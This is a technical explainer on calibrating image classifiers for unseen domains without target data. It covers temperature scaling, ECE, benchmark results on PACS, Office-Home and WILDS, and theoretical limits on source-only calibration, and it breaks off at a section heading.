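# Calibrating models for unseen domains without target-domain data

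## What is calibration, and what does it mean to have no target data?

An image classifier produces two things for every picture: a predicted class, and a number between 0 and 1 for how probable that class is. The number, the probability a model assigns to the class it predicts, is the confidence. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of a hundred predictions made at 70% confidence, a calibrated classifier gets seventy right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition reads

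$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability in this equation is taken over a particular distribution of inputs, so the same classifier can satisfy the equation on photographs but not on drawings.

In medical imaging, images with low-confidence predictions go to a physician, so a confident mistake can escape human review (Penso, 2025, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*). When a hospital installs a classifier trained on another hospital's images, its doctors need to know which predictions to trust before anyone there has collected data to check them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists this kind of move among the typical failures of machine learning.

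### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network yields one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a network might give a picture logits of 3 for dog, 1 for horse and 0 for house. The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The network therefore predicts dog with 84% confidence.

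Networks usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, averaged over examples. The loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a horse. Because confident errors raise the loss so much, training keeps confidence roughly in line with accuracy on the training images, but this can fail on new images. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the usual historical starting point for this problem, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of their day were far more overconfident than older, smaller ones. They suggested, without claiming to have proven it, that this happens because a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In one of their training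 runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL was getting worse.

### Measuring the gap

No finite test set holds enough predictions at exactly 70% confidence to check the definition directly. The common remedy is to sort predictions into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over these bins, weighted by bin size:

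$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $M$ the number of bins and $n$ the number of predictions. For a hundred invented predictions and three bins the sum looks like this:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
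| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 55% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90% | 15 | 9.0 |

The ECE is 1.0 + 1.5 + 9.0 = 11.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. The classifier is underconfident in the bottom bin, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between the two because its formula takes absolute values.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it is just the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy, as Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*. For the table, this lowers ECE to 9.5% (73.5% minus 64%), because the underconfident bin now cancels part of the overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins, while Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) used ten in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling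 Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, so it is unwise to read much into small differences between papers.

ECE in this form covers only the predicted class. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) use the term canonical calibration for a stricter requirement, which applies to all the class probabilities together. They note that most research on calibration under changing inputs has used the simpler version.

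There is a worse problem, which is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. Suppose half the pictures show dogs and half show horses, and a model assigns 50% to dog every time. Its calibration is perfect and nobody learns anything from it. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, exposes such a model:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

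where $p_i$ is the probability of dog for picture $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a dog and 0 for a horse. (With more than two classes, one sums the squared differences over all of them.) The constant 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A model that always has 90% confidence in one animal or the other, and is right nine times in ten, also has zero ECE, but its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The score thus reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate cases. The drawback is that a better Brier score may come from higher accuracy alone, with calibration no better than before.

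### Temperature scaling

One can improve calibration in two places. Training-time calibration changes the loss, the data or the procedure of training. Post-hoc calibration leaves the finished network's weights alone and adjusts its outputs. The standard post-hoc method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

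A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. At $T = 2$ the confidence for the dog picture drops from 84% to 63%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the method never changes the predicted class and is therefore accuracy-preserving.

To find $T$, one freezes the network, runs it on a labelled validation set that took no part in training, and picks the value with the lowest average NLL:

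$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

where $p_{y_i}(T)$ is the rescaled probability of the true class of example $i$. Suppose, again as an invention, that a validation set holds ten pictures which all have the logits 3, 1 and 0, and that six show dogs, three horses and one a house. The network answers "dog" ten times at 84% confidence and is right six times. The average NLL is 1.070 at $T = 1$, 0.914 at $T = 2$ and 0.957 at $T = 4$. The minimum lies near $T = 2.05$, where the confidence is 62%. It does not land on exactly 60% because one number cannot fit the frequencies of all three classes at once. In a real validation set thousands of different logit vectors have to share the same $T$, so the compromise is much coarser.

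Finding the best temperature is easy. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) presents it as a convex optimisation problem (strictly, the loss is convex in $1/T$), so any local minimum is also a global one. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard solver. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, the method reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.48% to 1.86%. It did not help a news-classification model whose ECE was already below 1%.

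All these figures are for in-distribution data. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The fitted $T$ corrects for the overconfidence measured on the validation set, so it suits images like those in that set.

### Source domains, target domains and PACS

A source domain is a data distribution that provides labelled examples for training or calibration. The target domain is the distribution on which people will use the model. Domain generalisation is the task of preparing a model for an unseen target domain using only data from source domains.

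The PACS benchmark, introduced by Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, illustrates this. It contains 9,991 images from four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) that share seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Earlier benchmarks had used photographs from different cameras or collections, and Li and colleagues found those differences too small to seriously test deep networks. They also thought such benchmarks gave little reason to study domain generalization, since more photographs are usually easy to get, whereas sketches are scarce.

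Researchers test models on PACS by training on three of its domains and testing on the fourth, for example training on photos, art and cartoons and testing on sketches (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). They repeat this with each domain as the target and average the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, using ordinary training and a 50-layer network, got 97.8% accuracy on unseen photos, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The photo figure may overstate how well the network generalises, because networks in these experiments, including those of Choi and colleagues, commonly start from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs.

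Much of the theory describes such changes as covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common while the relation between input and label stays the same. In symbols, $P_s(X) \neq P_t(X)$ but $P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$, where $s$ is the source and $t$ is the target. For example, a sketch of a giraffe still has the label "giraffe", even though the network's training data contained no such sketches.

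### What a calibrator may know in advance

"No target data" is one point on a scale. The table runs from the most informative material to the least.

| Available before the model meets the target domain | What one can do with it | Source-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data | Fit $T$ on the target itself | No |
| Unlabelled target data | Estimate how the target differs and correct for it | No |
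| Extra labelled source domains | Fit the calibrator on domains kept out of training | Yes |
| Simulated shifts or unrelated images | Fit on altered source images, or on images from outside the task | Yes |
| The training domains alone | Fit $T$ on held-out training-domain data, or change the training | Yes |

An oracle temperature is one fitted on labelled target data. Choi and colleagues include one in their comparisons as an ideal case that is impractical in many settings. It serves as a reference for what a single temperature could achieve. A source-fitted temperature comes from ordinary temperature scaling on held-out data from the training domains, and it is the baseline that any more sophisticated source-only method has to beat.

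With unlabelled target images, the task becomes unsupervised domain adaptation, the setting for much calibration research. The most common tool is importance weighting, which weights each source example by $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$, the ratio of how common such an input is in the target to how common it is in the source, and then fits $T$ on the weighted examples. Gong et al. and Dong et al. both point out that when the target contains inputs that hardly occur in the source, this ratio grows without bound and a few examples dominate the fit. Other methods avoid the weights. Penso estimates the classifier's accuracy on the target from its accuracy on the source and the discrepancy between the two domains, then calibrates to that estimate. Dong et al. add a term to the training loss that compares source and target images at similar confidence. All of these methods require a batch of images from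 the new hospital, though the images can be unlabelled.

Gong and colleagues do without that batch. They divide the available domains into one group for training the classifier and another for calibrating it, and keep the target out of both. A labelled source domain used only to fit the calibrator is called a calibration domain. The drawback is that the classifier cannot learn from it.

Simulation is easier because it requires only source images and an idea of what might change. Choi and colleagues exchange visual style between images from different source domains while fitting the temperature. Using images unrelated to the classification task requires even less thought about the target. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) expose post-hoc calibrators to a small number of such images. Whether this kind of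 material ranks above or below an extra labelled domain is debatable, and the table mostly orders material by how closely it is likely to resemble a real target.

### A disputed border

Researchers disagree about what counts as using no target information. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the field into "Target-Domain-Aware" and "Target-Domain-Agnostic" methods in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. They classify a method as target-aware if it learns from several known domains or builds a validation set to imitate a shift, because it then depends on "explicit or simulated target domain information". They count only changes to training as agnostic. Choi and colleagues say their method, which uses several source domains and simulates style changes, works without any target domain information. Zhang and colleagues mention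 it alongside methods that rely on augmented validation sets or known auxiliary domains.

If the test is whether any image from the target enters the fit, Choi and colleagues are right, and their method is source-only. The worry behind the stricter scheme is still a reasonable one. A simulated shift helps when its designer has guessed correctly what will change, and on PACS, whose domains are visual styles, exchanging styles is a very good guess. A hospital with a new scanner may be less lucky. But the same worry applies to the method of Zhang and colleagues, who filter fine detail out of some training images on the premise that shifts mainly alter fine detail. That is also a guess about the target, made somewhere else in the pipeline. It seems more useful to let "source-only calibration" cover every method that uses no target data, and to ask of each one how well its guess suits the domains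 on which its authors tested it. (Some papers reserve the term for the source-fitted temperature, which is narrower.)

Using target data to choose a method's settings also breaks the no-target-data condition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that if a paper doesn't say how its settings were chosen, they may have been chosen on the test domain. They compare three ways of choosing settings. Two are legitimate: pooling validation data from all training domains, and holding out each training domain in turn. The third, picking whatever works best on the test domain, they don't consider valid benchmarking, so they report its results only as an oracle and limit it to twenty tries per algorithm. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and ordinary selection as a measure of possible leakage. It recommends testing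 on several unseen domains at once, because settings that work unusually well on one domain will rarely do so on all of them. In calibration, if someone chose a method's settings by checking its ECE on sketches, the method is no longer source-only for sketches, even if no sketches were used to fit $T$.

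## How well does ordinary source calibration carry over to a new domain?

Ordinary source calibration usually carries over only in part. On a new domain, accuracy tends to fall much further than confidence. The classifier is then more overconfident than on the source, so the source-fitted temperature is too small.

### Why the temperature is too small

Take an invented classifier with two classes. Its confidence depends only on the difference $d$ between the larger and the smaller logit:

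$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 3 for every source image and the classifier gets 80% of these images right. At $T = 1$ its confidence is 95%, which is 15 points too high. To lower its confidence to 80%, we solve $3/T = \ln(0.8/0.2)$ and get $T = 2.16$. Now suppose that on the target domain $d$ falls to 2.5 and accuracy falls to 60%.

| | Logit difference | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.16 | T needed |
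|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3.0 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 2.16 |
| Target | 2.5 | 60% | 92% | 76% | 6.2 |

Temperature scaling fitted on source data halves the calibration gap on the target domain, from 32 points to 16. Closing the gap completely would take a temperature almost three times as large, and nothing in the source data indicates that value.

The size of the leftover gap follows from simple bookkeeping. Scaling makes average confidence on the source roughly equal to accuracy on the source, so the overconfidence that remains on the target is

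$$(\text{acc}_s - \text{acc}_t) - (\text{conf}_s - \text{conf}_t)$$

where $s$ is the source, $t$ is the target and both confidences are taken after scaling. In the example this is 20 points minus 4. The average gap closes only if confidence falls as far as accuracy does.

Real networks behave much like the invented one. Zhang and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption (noise, blur, fog and so on) to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths each. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 74.6%, and ECE rose from 4.2% to 22.6%. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so confidence fell by about 2 points, from about 99% to about 97%, while accuracy fell by 21. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 27 points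 and confidence by about 6.

### What the published results look like

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that methods which calibrate well in-distribution are often fragile under shift. Zhang and colleagues cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) for this finding. Most later papers include the source-fitted temperature as a baseline, so a fair number of results are now available for it. The table gives the ECE in percent before and after scaling, for networks with ordinary training.

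| Results from | Target data | What changes | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | Image corruption | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| | CIFAR-100-C | Image corruption | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 25.8 | 36.2 |
| | Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | Hospital | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| | iWildCam (wild animals) | Camera location | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| | FMoW (satellite images) | Region and year | 41.9 | 5.7 |
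| | Office-Home | Visual style | 36.5 | 15.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | PACS | Visual style | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| | VLCS | Photo collection | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| | Office-Home | Visual style | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| | Digits-DG | Style of digits | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Gong and colleagues | Office-Home | Visual style | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| | DomainNet | Visual style | 17.0 | 16.9 |

Choi and colleagues left out one domain at a time, as is usual on PACS, and fitted the temperature on held-out images from the other three. Gong and colleagues instead trained on one domain of Office-Home or two of DomainNet. They concluded that a temperature taken directly from the source "fails for both datasets". On DomainNet, an oracle temperature reduced ECE to 2.0%, so a good temperature existed, but fitting on source data did not find it.

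Three papers tested a source-fitted temperature on Office-Home, which contains 65 classes of everyday objects shown as art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The temperature reduced ECE by 21 points in one paper and by less than one point in another, and raised it by almost two points in the third. The shift alone cannot explain differences this large, since all three papers moved between the same four styles.

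The starting models explain more of the difference in improvement. Zhang and colleagues' network, trained on three domains, classified only 34.2% of unseen-domain images correctly, while Gong and colleagues report 63.4% for classifiers also trained on three. The weaker network was extremely overconfident, so there was a lot for scaling to correct. Even after scaling, its ECE was 15.1%, higher than the other two papers measured without scaling. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how well calibration has carried over.

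### Overconfidence on the source data

The effect of a source-fitted temperature on target ECE depends heavily on how overconfident the network was on the source. Zhang and colleagues' figures for 50-layer networks with ordinary training show this. The rows are ordered from least to most overconfident on in-distribution data.

| Training data | In-distribution ECE, before and after | Shifted ECE, before and after | Reduction under shift (points) |
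|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 → 1.1 | 22.6 → 15.2 | 7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.6 → 2.9 | 35.5 → 14.3 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 → 2.3 | 38.3 → 14.1 | 24 |
| Office-Home | 18.6 → 3.1 | 36.5 → 15.1 | 21 |

The CIFAR-10 network was only slightly overconfident on in-distribution data, so temperature scaling made a small adjustment that helped little on corrupted images. The other three models were badly overconfident on both in-distribution and shifted data, and scaling improved their calibration on both. After scaling, all four had calibration errors of around 14% to 15% on shifted data, compared with 1% to 3% on in-distribution data.

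By the same reasoning, scaling should do harm when a network is underconfident on its source data but overconfident on the target. Fitting to the source data gives a temperature below 1, which raises the network's confidence on every image. The results of Gong and colleagues on DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in six styles, closely fit this prediction. They trained a classifier on each of the fifteen possible pairs of styles and tested it on each of the four remaining styles, giving sixty results.

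The average over the sixty hardly moves, from 17.0% to 16.9%. Sorted by training pair, though, the results are strikingly regular:

- For six of the pairs, the source-fitted temperature lowered ECE on all four targets.
- For eight pairs it raised ECE on all four.
- For the last pair it made practically no difference on any.

Even the size of the change barely depended on the target. Across target styles, scaling worsened ECE by 3.9 to 4.3 points after training on quick doodles and photographs, and improved it by 3.0 to 3.7 points after training on infographics and clipart.

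The same thing happened with their Office-Home classifiers. Scaling slightly improved calibration on all three targets for the classifier trained on clipart. It made the other three classifiers worse on every target, by as much as 5 points for those trained on art or product pictures. Most likely, some of these classifiers were underconfident on their own domain. If so, a fitted temperature below 1 is a sign, available without target data, that scaling will probably do harm on a domain where accuracy drops.

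Source-fitted temperature scaling more often worsens calibration on a new domain when the network was trained with a method that restrains confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods on CIFAR-10-C using a 121-layer network, and scaling raised ECE for six of them. For one of the six, it lowered in-distribution ECE from 1.6% to 1.1% but raised ECE on the corrupted images from 11.5% to 14.1%, so checking only in-distribution ECE would have missed the harm.

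The worst result in the first table, the rise from 25.8% to 36.2% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, has a different cause. Tiny-ImageNet contains small pictures from 200 classes, and the temperature fitted for this network also raised ECE on the ordinary test images, from 8.3% to 15.0%, so the fit was already bad before any shift. Four of the twelve combinations of network and training method on Tiny-ImageNet got a temperature that raised in-distribution ECE by 7 to 13 points. All four also did worse on the corrupted images, in one case going from 20.4% to 47.8%. It is hard to tell why these fits failed, but the 50-layer network with ordinary training had no such trouble on the same data, so we can infer little about shift from these failures. They do show that a fitted temperature should be tested on separate source images before it is used anywhere else.

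### The doubt about the best results

The most impressive figures in the first table are for iWildCam and FMoW. Like Camelyon17, both data sets belong to WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. Some WILDS data sets have a validation split that is itself shifted, for example one with photographs from cameras absent from the training data. A temperature fitted on such a split is fitted to data from outside the training domain. This is still source-only calibration in the broad sense, but it is closer to using a separate calibration domain than to ordinary temperature scaling.

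Zhang and colleagues say they followed the official splits and fitted the temperature on "the validation set", but they do not specify which one. On iWildCam, the variants of their own method reached 60% to 64% accuracy on the validation images and 72% to 77% on the test images. In-distribution images are rarely harder than shifted ones, so these validation images probably came from cameras not seen in training.

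On FMoW, temperature scaling could only have reduced ECE from 41.9% to 5.7% if the network was nearly as overconfident on the validation images as on the test images. Either the validation split was shifted too, or the network was so overconfident in general that the change of region and year added little. In both cases, the temperature fitted on the validation images was already close to the best one for the test images, so the result isn't evidence that temperature scaling works when the two temperatures are far apart.

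Camelyon17 provides better evidence. The task is to detect tumours in small patches of tissue, and the test patches come from a different hospital. In a separate experiment with transformer networks, Zhang and colleagues label the validation split as in-distribution, which seems consistent with the results. One transformer with ordinary training fell from 92.3% accuracy on validation patches to 82.4% on test patches, while its ECE rose from 6.7% to 16.3%. Adding accuracy and ECE as before gives a mean confidence of about 99% on both splits, so confidence barely changed as accuracy fell by ten points. For the convolutional network in the first table, the source-fitted temperature halved ECE on Camelyon17, from 12.2% to 6.2%. If that temperature was fitted on the same in-distribution split, halving is a more realistic expectation for a new hospital than the near-complete correction on FMoW.

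### How far accuracy falls

What remains after scaling depends largely on how hard the new domain is. Gong and colleagues also trained and calibrated classifiers on three Office-Home domains at a time and tested them on the fourth:

| Target | Accuracy | ECE with source-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 75.6% | 3.4% |
| Product pictures | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| Art | 59.2% | 5.6% |
| Clipart | 45.0% | 16.0% |

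The same method gives an acceptable result on two of the targets and a poor one on clipart. Choi and colleagues found a similar gradient across the PACS domains. With the source-fitted temperature, ECE was 1.0% on photographs, 9.7% on art, 11.3% on cartoons and 14.2% on sketches. Each figure is within 1.4 points of the ECE without scaling, so the temperature contributed almost nothing to the good result on photographs.

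Dong and colleagues directly compared calibration on the source and target domains. They calibrated their networks on the source with soft-ECE, a smoothed version of ECE that can be used as a training loss, so their results apply to source calibration in general rather than to temperature scaling in particular.

| Source → target | ECE on source | ECE on target |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of digits → a third (MNIST) | 1.5% | 16.2% |
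| PACS art, cartoons and sketches → photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs → sketches | 1.5% | 55.8% |

Good calibration on the source was no indication of good calibration on the target, and the lowest source ECE in the table goes with by far the highest target ECE. The authors also tested ordinary temperature scaling on digits. When the target was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it changed the ECE of a small network from 61.9% to 61.3%. The source there was two collections of handwritten digits, which networks typically classify almost perfectly. There was probably hardly any overconfidence to measure, and so no reason for the temperature to move far from 1. (This assumes that they fitted it on source data, as the separate oracle in their comparison suggests.)

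For unseen PACS photographs, Dong and colleagues report a target ECE of 22.3%, while Choi and colleagues report about 1%. The networks and calibration methods differ, but pre-training may matter more. Choi and colleagues used a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so photographs were not really a new domain for it. Whether a domain is unseen depends on all the data the network was trained on, including pre-training data from outside the benchmark.

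A new domain can also be easier than the source, and then a temperature fitted on the source makes the network underconfident. VLCS consists of four photo collections with five shared classes. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced ECE on three of the collections but raised it from 2.3% to 5.4% on the fourth, Caltech. The network was already close to calibrated on Caltech, and a temperature suited to harder pictures most likely made it underconfident. In the invented example, a target with a logit difference of 3.5 and 97% accuracy would already be calibrated, and dividing the logit difference by 2.16 would lower confidence to 83%.

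Dong and colleagues worked out exactly when calibration carries over under covariate shift. A classifier is as well calibrated on the target as on the source if, at every confidence level, the images that receive that confidence have the same average chance of being classified correctly in both domains. The images can look completely different. Overall accuracy could in principle also be lower on the target, if the classifier gave low confidence to more images and kept the same accuracy at each confidence level. The networks above mostly failed to do this, because their confidence stayed high on images they got wrong. Checking whether a particular new domain meets the condition takes data from that domain.

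## What can be guaranteed about a domain nobody has sampled?

No method can guarantee calibration on a new domain without assuming something about that domain. A short argument proves this and shows what kind of assumption would help.

### Two worlds with the same source data

Suppose someone trains and calibrates a classifier, by any method, on labelled photographs of dogs and horses (the source data), and it then labels sketches (the target domain) with confidence $c$. The classifier could be right about every sketch (world A), or every sketch could show the other animal (world B). The photographs are identical in both worlds, so the classifier and its confidence are too.

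Accuracy on the sketches is 100% in world A and 0% in world B, so the calibration gap is $1 - c$ in A and $c$ in B. The two gaps add up to 1, so the larger one is at least 0.5. Giving every sketch 50% confidence minimizes the larger gap, but the confidence is still off by 50 points in both worlds.

If only a share $q$ of the target images is unlike anything in the source, the same reasoning gives a weaker bound. Target accuracy then differs by $q$ between the two worlds while mean confidence stays the same, so in at least one world mean confidence differs from accuracy by at least $q/2$. ECE is at least as large as this difference, so it is also at least $q/2$ in that world.

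The argument works for any range of possible accuracies, even though World B itself is unrealistic, since people who draw a horse rarely label it "dog". In the last section, accuracy on unseen Office-Home styles ranged from 45% to 76%. If we know only that range for a set of images, any mean confidence we choose in advance could differ from the actual accuracy by 15 points or more.

Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, since a given sketch has one fixed label in each. Assuming covariate shift alone is therefore too weak to rule out either one. Unlabelled sketches wouldn't distinguish the two worlds either, because they look the same in both.

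### When calibration data and target overlap

Gong and colleagues add a second assumption to covariate shift, which is that every kind of image found in the target also occurs in the calibration domains, even if rarely. Let $P_c$ be the distribution of calibration images, $P_t$ that of target images, $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_c(x)$ their ratio, and $L$ the NLL of an example at some temperature. Since the relation between image and label is the same in both domains, it cancels, and weighting the calibration examples by $w$ gives exactly the target loss:

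$$\mathbb{E}_{t}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{c}[w\,L]$$

Without target data $w$ is unknown, and ordinary temperature scaling in effect sets it to 1. The resulting error is

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{c}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{t}[L]\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{c}[(1-w)L]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{c}[(1-w)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{c}[L^2]}$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of $w$ over the calibration domain is always 1, because $\sum_x P_c(x)\,P_t(x)/P_c(x) = \sum_x P_t(x) = 1$. The first factor is therefore the standard deviation of $w$, and

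$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \sum_x \frac{P_t(x)^2}{P_c(x)} - 1 = d_2(P_t \,\|\, P_c) - 1$$

The quantity $d_2$ is the exponential of a Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical.

In an invented example, the target consists of two kinds of image in equal proportion, and the loss is 0.2 on the first kind and 1.0 on the second.

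| Calibration domain | $w$ for each kind | Variance of $w$ | Loss on calibration domain | Loss on target | Actual gap | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% first, 10% second | 0.56 and 5 | 1.78 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 60% first, 40% second | 0.83 and 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The bound also limits the harm from a badly chosen temperature. Suppose the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ at both the temperature fitted on the calibration domain and the oracle temperature. Each temperature's loss then differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the calibration and target domains. By definition, the fitted temperature's loss on the calibration domain is no higher than the oracle's, so its target loss exceeds the oracle's by at most $2\varepsilon$.

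A calibration set therefore gains from including a domain that resembles the target. If a share $\lambda$ of the calibration data is distributed exactly like the target, $w$ can't exceed $1/\lambda$, so its variance is at most $1/\lambda - 1$. With one such domain among five of equal size, the variance is at most 4, however much the other four differ from the target. Gong and colleagues use several calibration domains, and clusters of similar images within them, for this reason.

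However, the bound is a weak guarantee. It applies to the NLL, which mixes accuracy and calibration, and does not limit ECE. Gong and colleagues also loosen it in the last step by replacing the product of the two factors with half the sum of their squares. In the second row of the table, this raises the bound from 0.13 to 0.23, and the loosened bound would stay above zero even if the two domains were identical.

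If the calibration domain contains no images of the second kind, the variance is infinite and the two-world argument applies in full. This is the normal situation on PACS at the level of pixels, because photographs and sketches share practically no images. The distributions of a network's internal features overlap more, but comparing those instead requires assuming that images with the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains. Computing the variance also requires images from the target domain. The bound is still a reason to prefer varied calibration data.

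### What unlabelled target images would add

With unlabelled target images, one can estimate the weights $w$ and use importance weighting. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, train a second network to tell source images from target images. If the two sets are the same size and this network gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the target, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted fit is reliable only if the shift is a covariate shift, the two domains overlap, and the weights are accurate.

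Their experiments show how much calibration depends on accurate weights. One experiment reversed the proportions of two CIFAR-10 classes, from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target, so the true weights were known. Changing class proportions is arguably not covariate shift, but weighting by class corrects for it just as well. ECE on the target was 12.4% with a source-fitted temperature, 3.0% with the weighted fit and 2.7% with an oracle temperature.

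On Office-Home, Pampari and Ermon had to estimate the weights. Over the twelve pairs of source and target styles, the average ECE was 9.6% with an unweighted temperature, 9.8% with a weighted one and 3.6% with the oracle. Weighting helped on six pairs and hurt on the other six. It helped Platt scaling more, a more flexible post-hoc method that can change the predicted class, reducing the average ECE from 13.4% to 8.8%. They conclude that the quality of the estimated weights limits the method on real data.

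*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) introduced TransCal, a refinement that uses the weights to estimate the target ECE itself. A learned parameter reduces the estimate's bias, and control variates reduce its variance. (A control variate is a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the estimate, so it can be used to subtract part of the noise.) TransCal still depends on covariate shift and on source data that cover the target.

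*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses neither weights nor source data. In temperature scaling, correct predictions lower $T$ and wrong ones raise it, so finding the right $T$ for the target requires labelled examples with about the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the real target images. *PseudoCal* makes such examples by blending pairs of target images, say 65% of one and 35% of another, and labelling each blend with the class that the network predicted for the dominant image. The network then classifies the blends. If its answer changes, the dominant image probably lay close to the boundary between two classes, and the blend counts as an error. *PseudoCal* then fits $T$ on the blends as if they were ordinary validation data.

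The method relies on the cluster assumption, which is that images of one class lie close together in the network's features and the boundaries between classes run through sparsely populated regions. If this holds, images far from a boundary are mostly classified correctly. World B violates the assumption because the classifier is wrong there even on the clearest sketches, yet the blends would look the same as in world A. Hu and colleagues report substantial improvements even for a model with only 30% accuracy on the target, but Penso found that existing methods using unlabelled target data often fail when the gap between the domains is large.

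### Calibration on several source domains at once

Comparing source domains with one another can provide some information even when there are no target images. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 90% probability of illness to certain patients in two hospitals. 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. The classifier may look perfectly calibrated on pooled data, but the features behind its prediction evidently relate to illness differently in the two hospitals, so there is little reason to trust them in a third.

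For a classifier $f$ that outputs the probability of illness, Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration in every training domain $e$ separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=e] = \alpha \quad \text{for every output } \alpha \text{ and every training domain } e$$

A feature is spurious if its relation to the label varies between domains. Marks that technicians put on X-rays are spurious, whereas the signs of an infection are not, because they look the same everywhere. A classifier calibrated on all training domains is also invariant, meaning that a given output corresponds to the same frequency of illness in each of them. Conversely, relabelling the outputs of any invariant classifier can calibrate it on all training domains without raising its mean squared error in any domain.

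#### The theorem

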